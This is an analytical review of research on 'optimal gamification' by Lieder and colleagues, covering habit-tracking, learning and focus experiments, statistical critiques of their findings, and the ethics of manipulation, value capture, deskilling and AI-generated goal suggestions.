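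The group with points reported success on an average of 14.71 of the 21 days, compared with 11.64 in each of the other groups. Lieder and colleagues report p-values of 0.001 or less, but their Poisson regression assumes that the variance of the counts roughly equals their mean. The variance in the points group was about three times the mean, so these p-values are too small. Ordinary t-tests on the published averages give p-values of roughly 0.04 and 0.03, so the evidence for a difference is moderate.

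The bot also could not check the answers. Only people in the points group gained points for answering yes and lost them for answering no, so some of the difference may be in what people reported rather than in what they drank.

The advantage did not clearly persist after the points stopped. Participants reported drinking the water on 1.8 days in the week before the trial and on just over 5 days a week afterwards, with no significant difference between the groups. Self-rated habit strength rose in all three groups, also without a significant difference. Lieder and colleagues suggest that setting and tracking a goal may be enough for lasting change, but they caution that the groups were small. The trial may also have been too short, because the intervention lasted 21 days and, according to the model, a new habit takes 22 successes to establish.

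No group in the trial received a constant number of points. Lieder and colleagues argue that the group with fixed messages was a similar comparison because it received the same praise for every success, but those participants had no score to build up or protect. The trial is therefore evidence for adding points to a habit tracker, but it doesn't show whether computed points work better than constant ones.

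The paper reports its group sizes inconsistently. The abstract lists 43 people in the points group and 48 and 51 in the control groups, for a total of 142. The methods section lists a total of 132, with 41 people in the group without reminders. It first lists 43 people in the points group and 48 in the group with messages only, then swaps these two numbers when reporting how many people the analysis included.

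### Learning and attention

Learning a new skill resembles a report that someone keeps putting off, because early attempts mostly fail and the benefits come later. *How should we incentivize learning?* (Xu, Wirzberger and Lieder, 2019) tested optimal gamification on this problem with 450 Mechanical Turk workers. Players steered a spaceship across a grid, either one square at a time or by finding the one letter key that teleported it to its destination. They lost a point for each move or guess and earned 20 for each arrival. Always searching for the key would have earned 154 points on average, compared with 8 for never searching.

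Half of the players also saw "brain points", which measured how much each choice improved their long-term prospects. Among people who had not guessed a key on their first move, these points raised the share who later guessed one from 32% to 46% (p = 0.02). The share who found the key rose from 15% to 24%, just short of significance (p = 0.052). The average score doubled from 24 to 48. The reported p-value of 0.04 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.08. The control group saw no brain points, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of computing the points from the effect of being told that guessing was worthwhile.

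In *What to learn next?*, Pauly, Heindrich and colleagues (2022) adapted the method for Dawn of Civilisation, an app for learning English. In an online experiment with a simplified task, the points led people to make better choices about what to study and to learn more.

The group also applied the method to distraction. In *Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work*, Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues (2024) describe a desktop app that asks users what they intend to do and which programs and websites they need for it. Users lose 2.5 points when they open anything else and another 1.3 for every seven seconds they stay there. They earn 1 point for returning to work. Even a brief distraction therefore loses them 1.5 points overall, so they can't build up a score by repeatedly getting distracted and returning.

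In a field experiment lasting several days, participants stayed more focused on their tasks and reported feeling more motivated and better able to resist temptation. The points may not fully explain these improvements, because each deduction came with an alarm sound and a reminder of the user's goal, either of which could bring someone back to work on its own.

### What remains in use

The Tübingen group announced in October 2019, in *Article about To-Do List Gamification Project in Scientific American*, that it was turning its research into an app for everyday use and would test it in field experiments. No results from a field test of the to-do list app appear to have followed. The Rationality Enhancement Group closed in 2023, when Lieder moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

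As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the to-do list service or its connection to CompliceX still runs. The group published its code, so a developer could in principle set up a new server. In March 2024, Lieder and colleagues described the Good Habit Bot as freely available on Telegram, but its current status is unclear.

Lieder's new group at UCLA, the Rational Altruism Lab, still works on software for personal goals. Its *Digital Companions for Goal-Setting, Goal-Achievement, and Self-Improvement* page describes assistants that help people turn their values into goals and achieve them. However, the lab's *Digital tools and interventions* page includes no to-do list tool that people can use now, and several of the research areas it lists concern moral learning and decision-making.

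InsightApp, a more recent app from Lieder and a former Tübingen colleague, uses game elements to teach strategies for coping with stress and anxiety. Amo and Lieder (2025) tested it and called their results mixed.

The lab's latest listed work on optimal gamification itself returns to language learning. *Optimal Gamification of Self-Directed Learning*, by Pauly, Kukamjad and colleagues, evaluates the method in an English-learning app under real-world conditions. The lab lists it as submitted to a journal.

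## Who steers, and whether people stay free to choose

Lieder and his co-authors present optimal gamification as help that leaves people in charge. The software attaches points to options but doesn't remove any options, so users keep "complete freedom over what to do". The researchers expect direct instructions from software to undermine motivation. They base this on self-determination theory, which holds that people are better motivated when they experience an action as their own choice.

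Points and fines both leave every option open, so that is a weak standard of freedom. The shaping theorem supports a better defence of points. A fine changes which option is worth choosing, whereas correctly designed points add the same total to every route. Someone who thinks far enough ahead therefore has the same reasons for choosing as before. The points can only sway people who would otherwise have neglected the later consequences, and they sway them towards the goals in the model.

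### Whose goals the points serve

The theorem holds for any goals, whoever chose them. In the to-do list software, users enter their own goals and say how much each is worth. But an employer could run the same calculation with different values. Suppose a worker can either write a report or take a training course, and values the course more. If the employer enters a high value for the report and almost nothing for the course, the course gets negative points. The theorem still guarantees that the incentives aren't counterproductive, but only for the employer's goals.

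In the 2019 paper, Lieder and his co-authors mention in passing that tax rates or company pay schemes could change pay-offs directly, as happened in the flight game. They treat this mainly as a practical matter, since most designers can't change taxes or salaries but can easily add points. There is also a moral difference, because a user can delete an app, while an employee can't easily refuse a pay scheme and a taxpayer can't refuse a tax.

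In the essay experiments, the researchers set the goals by offering bonuses. For Experiment 4, they also set the value of participants' time in the software, using the average wage for other work on Mechanical Turk. On those assumptions, the essays in the $1 project were a waste of time, so they got negative points. Those points were reasonable advice for someone who only wanted the money, but a participant who found one of the topics interesting would have seen the same negative number.

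### What participants were told

Players in Experiment 1 did not know that the researchers had altered the pay-offs on their maps. This did little harm in a game with a bonus of at most $2, especially because the bonus depended on a player's rank within their own group. Outside a game, people who see only the altered figures can't tell what their options are worth or whether the changes help them.

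In Experiment 2, the researchers told players that the stars were meant to help pilots make better, less short-sighted decisions, and that the difference in stars between two flights predicted a difference in long-run earnings. The true pay-offs stayed visible. Integrated stars still helped players, so the method can apparently work without secrecy.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Carter (2020), in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, proposes that someone violates a person's freedom of thought if they cause the person to acquire a belief or desire in a way that bypasses the person's own faculties, and the person can't easily give it up. Carter's examples involve brain implants, including some that people agreed to. The explained stars are far from meeting this condition, since players could think about the advice and ignore it. Even the altered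 maps probably don't meet it, because players read the numbers and reasoned about them. But Carter doesn't claim that all manipulation takes this form, so the maps could still be objectionable as concealment.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A to-do list that openly displays points for the user's own goals is unlikely to fall under this ban. A work platform that secretly changed the apparent value of tasks would come closer, but the ban would still apply only if significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely.

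### Whether participants felt free

In the exit survey of Experiment 4, participants reported how freely they could choose their tasks and how much they felt the website manipulated them. The group sizes in the table are derived from the published test statistics.

| Display | People who answered | Median autonomy | Median intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal points | 19 | 6.2 | 0.50 |
| No points | 12 | 5.1 | 1.75 |
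| Points based on length | 18 | 4.9 | 1.50 |

People with optimal points gave the most favourable answers about autonomy and intrusion, but the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.22 and p = 0.76, respectively). Lieder and his co-authors conclude that gamification had no effect on either feeling, but the data are too limited to support that conclusion.

The paper gives what it calls 95% confidence intervals for the group averages, but these match its test results only if they are about half as wide as true 95% intervals. Recalculated at the correct width, the interval for the effect of optimal points, compared with a plain list, is about −0.5 to +2.0 for autonomy and −1.6 to +0.9 for intrusion. The survey results are therefore compatible with either a clear benefit or a modest harm. Only 49 of the 131 participants answered the survey, and those who disliked being steered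 may have left before then.

A larger survey would still measure only how people felt. The players in Experiment 1 could truthfully have reported feeling free, because they didn't know that anyone had changed their maps. Hidden influence often works because people don't notice it. Judging whether an app manipulates its users requires knowing what the designers told them, whose goals the points serve and whether users can turn the points off.

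### When the score replaces the goal

Points might also change what people care about. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who wore Fitbit step counters on a long holiday in Europe with friends. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily target. Nguyen calls this value capture, which happens when people adopt a simplified version of a value, usually a number, from an outside source and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own lives.

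Nguyen thinks the problem remains even when people consent. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want the numbers to motivate them, but they risk losing the chance to adjust their values in light of experience. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, the obvious measure of success was climbing ever harder routes. Pursuing it made Nguyen miserable, and Nguyen began to enjoy climbing only after aiming to move elegantly instead. Someone who judges their climbing by the official difficulty scale may never discover that a different aim suits them better.

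This objection applies less to optimal gamification than to a step counter, because users decide what their goals are worth. But they still have to put that worth into a number. A student might value a machine learning course at 1,000 and a seminar at 500, then find the seminar far more absorbing. The points will keep favouring the course until the student changes the numbers. Nguyen also describes a subtler form of capture, in which people still express their values in the old, rich terms but judge their decisions by the metric. For example, a student might talk about a love of learning but count a day as good only if it earned 700 points.

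The mathematics offers some protection because every route earns the same total, so people have no high score to chase. Designers remove this protection if they add a constant to the points and never subtract it.

Nguyen does not object to people using a metric they keep under their control. A person might count steps for a few months, then ask whether they feel healthier and keep, change or abandon the target. A to-do list app could support this by regularly prompting users to reconsider what their goals are worth. That would not be a complete safeguard, since Nguyen has observed that many cases of value capture begin as harmless use of a proxy.

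The freedom to stop matters too. In a public talk described in the Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026), Nguyen contrasted games, which people choose to play and can later judge, with institutional scores that they can't escape. On this view, an app could be acceptable if someone uses it voluntarily but would be objectionable if an employer required it and ranked staff by their points.

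Points could also weaken people's existing reasons for doing something. In Experiment 4, survey respondents with optimal points reported more motivation than those with a plain list (p = 0.015), but the points were still available at the time. Testing for a loss of motivation requires taking the points away. The Good Habit Bot trial did this and found no significant difference between the groups afterwards, which is only mildly reassuring because the groups were small.

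More direct evidence of problems comes from Habitica, a task manager that rewards users for finishing tasks and punishes them for missing deadlines. *Counterproductive effects of gamification* (2019) identified seven kinds of counterproductive effect through an in-depth interview with one user. In a two-week field study, all 45 users experienced such effects to some degree. One of the more common was punishment during especially productive periods, when users were too busy to tick off their tasks in time. Less often, users relabelled tasks as habits with no due date to avoid punishment. Users who experienced more of these effects also tended to find the reward system inappropriate.

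The abstract mentions no comparison group with an ordinary to-do list, so the study does not establish that Habitica made people less productive overall. Lieder could also reply that Habitica does not compute its rewards from long-term value. But better calculations would not enable an app that relies on ticked boxes to count work that a busy user hasn't recorded, or stop users from describing their tasks in whatever way avoids a penalty.

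### Whether people forget how to plan

If software makes the best long-term choice look best immediately, people have less reason to think ahead. Lieder and Griffiths intended the points to take over long-term planning. This helps while the software is available, but users who lose access to it might be worse off than if they had never relied on it.

In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher examines a distinction that explains this worry. The scientist David Krakauer separates "complementary" tools, which build a mental skill, from "competitive" tools, which replace it. The abacus is complementary because people who master it can often picture the beads and calculate without it. The calculator is competitive because people who rely on it are no better at arithmetic when it is taken away, and may be worse. Krakauer fears that AI is filling the world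 with competitive tools.

Optimal gamification is closer to a calculator than to an abacus. Users see that one task earns 15 points and another loses 3, but not the reasoning behind the numbers. A version that taught users, as an abacus does, would show where each choice leads and gradually withdraw the points as they learned to work out the consequences for themselves.

Danaher thinks Krakauer's division is too simple. Some tools remain useful without training people or replacing them, such as a notepad for someone who thinks best on paper. Tools also change which mental tasks people have to do. A to-do list spares them from remembering everything, but they have to write it, keep it and consult it. Danaher concludes that people should judge such trade-offs case by case, and warns against assuming that new tools will turn out well just because writing did.

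The trade may be a good one here, because the software compares all 1,024 states of a ten-item list, which nobody can do in their head. Users still have to decide what they want, break it into tasks and estimate how long each will take. But they could lose the ordinary habit of asking where a choice will lead.

Lieder and his co-authors raise this danger themselves. People learn how far ahead they need to look from the situations they face, so a setting where the next step is always a reliable guide could teach them to look no further. A preliminary follow-up experiment suggested that this may not happen as long as the environment stays the same. That is limited reassurance, because players can do well on a familiar flight map by remembering the route. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether points affect planning in other environments.

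They also agree that such tools should be accompanied by efforts to improve people's own decision-making, and they have worked on using AI and points to teach planning strategies. Someone who shares Krakauer's concern would find teaching the most acceptable use of the method. Danaher's approach would also allow users to rely on the points permanently if they gained more from the time and effort saved than they lost in skill.

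### When software chooses the goals

So far the user has chosen the goals. Software that also chooses them has much more influence, because the points then make its choice attractive at every later step. Lieder's group built an early version of such software. *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 259 participants in which it made matters worse.

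Users supplied all the goals, and the software told them which to pursue first. It first asked for the most important thing they wanted to achieve in their lives and set its value at 100%. Users then entered other goals, rated each as a percentage of that one, divided the goals into milestones and estimated the hours required. Stojcheski and colleagues' to-do list algorithm assigned points to the milestones, and the software recommended the goal containing the milestone worth the most points per hour.

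One group received these recommendations, another received random picks from the goals they had entered, and a third chose their own most important goal without the software. Participants rated the computed recommendations as less useful and less interesting than self-chosen or randomly picked goals. They were no more satisfied with the computed recommendations than with the random ones (0.61 against 0.57 on a scale from −3 to 3), and were less inclined to use the software again.

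Motivation was also lower with the software. The median rating was 6.3 out of 10 for a computed recommendation, 6 for a random one and 8 for a self-chosen goal. People planned to spend a median of 2 hours on the recommended goal in the following week, compared with 8 hours on a self-chosen one. Part of that gap may come from the instructions, since people using the software set goals for the next month and the unassisted group set goals for the next week. Neither this difference nor a preference for one's own choices can explain why random picks did better than computed ones.

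Lieder and colleagues found that the software mostly recommended small goals that people could finish quickly. They suspect that users underestimated how long the small goals would take and how much more their important goals were worth, perhaps because the scale ran only from 1% to 100%. The algorithm probably contributed too, because it adds a large constant and divides it by the hours required, which gives short tasks a big advantage.

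Language models can now write goals from scratch, which creates a different problem. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write reflections on the past year. Half then wrote three goals for themselves. The others had to retype, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections.

The AI's goals scored higher for qualities such as being specific and measurable (4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves). But people felt much less ownership of the AI's goals (4.19 against 6.22 on a seven-point scale) and less commitment to them (4.53 against 6.05). Among the 332 participants who returned two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. The loss of ownership was greatest among people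 with little confidence in their abilities, who may be especially likely to seek this kind of help.

The experiment tested an extreme form of assistance, since participants could not edit or reject what the AI wrote. Chi and colleagues contrast it with chatbots that guide people in writing their own goals. In an earlier trial, those chatbots improved the quality of people's goals but did not increase their commitment, so letting people write their own goals may preserve their motivation without increasing it.

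These results support the original design of optimal gamification, in which people set the goals and software calculates the points. If software makes suggestions, Lieder and colleagues propose asking users whether to prioritise the top suggestion or pick another. Neither experiment gave participants that choice, so nobody yet knows how much of the lost motivation it would restore.
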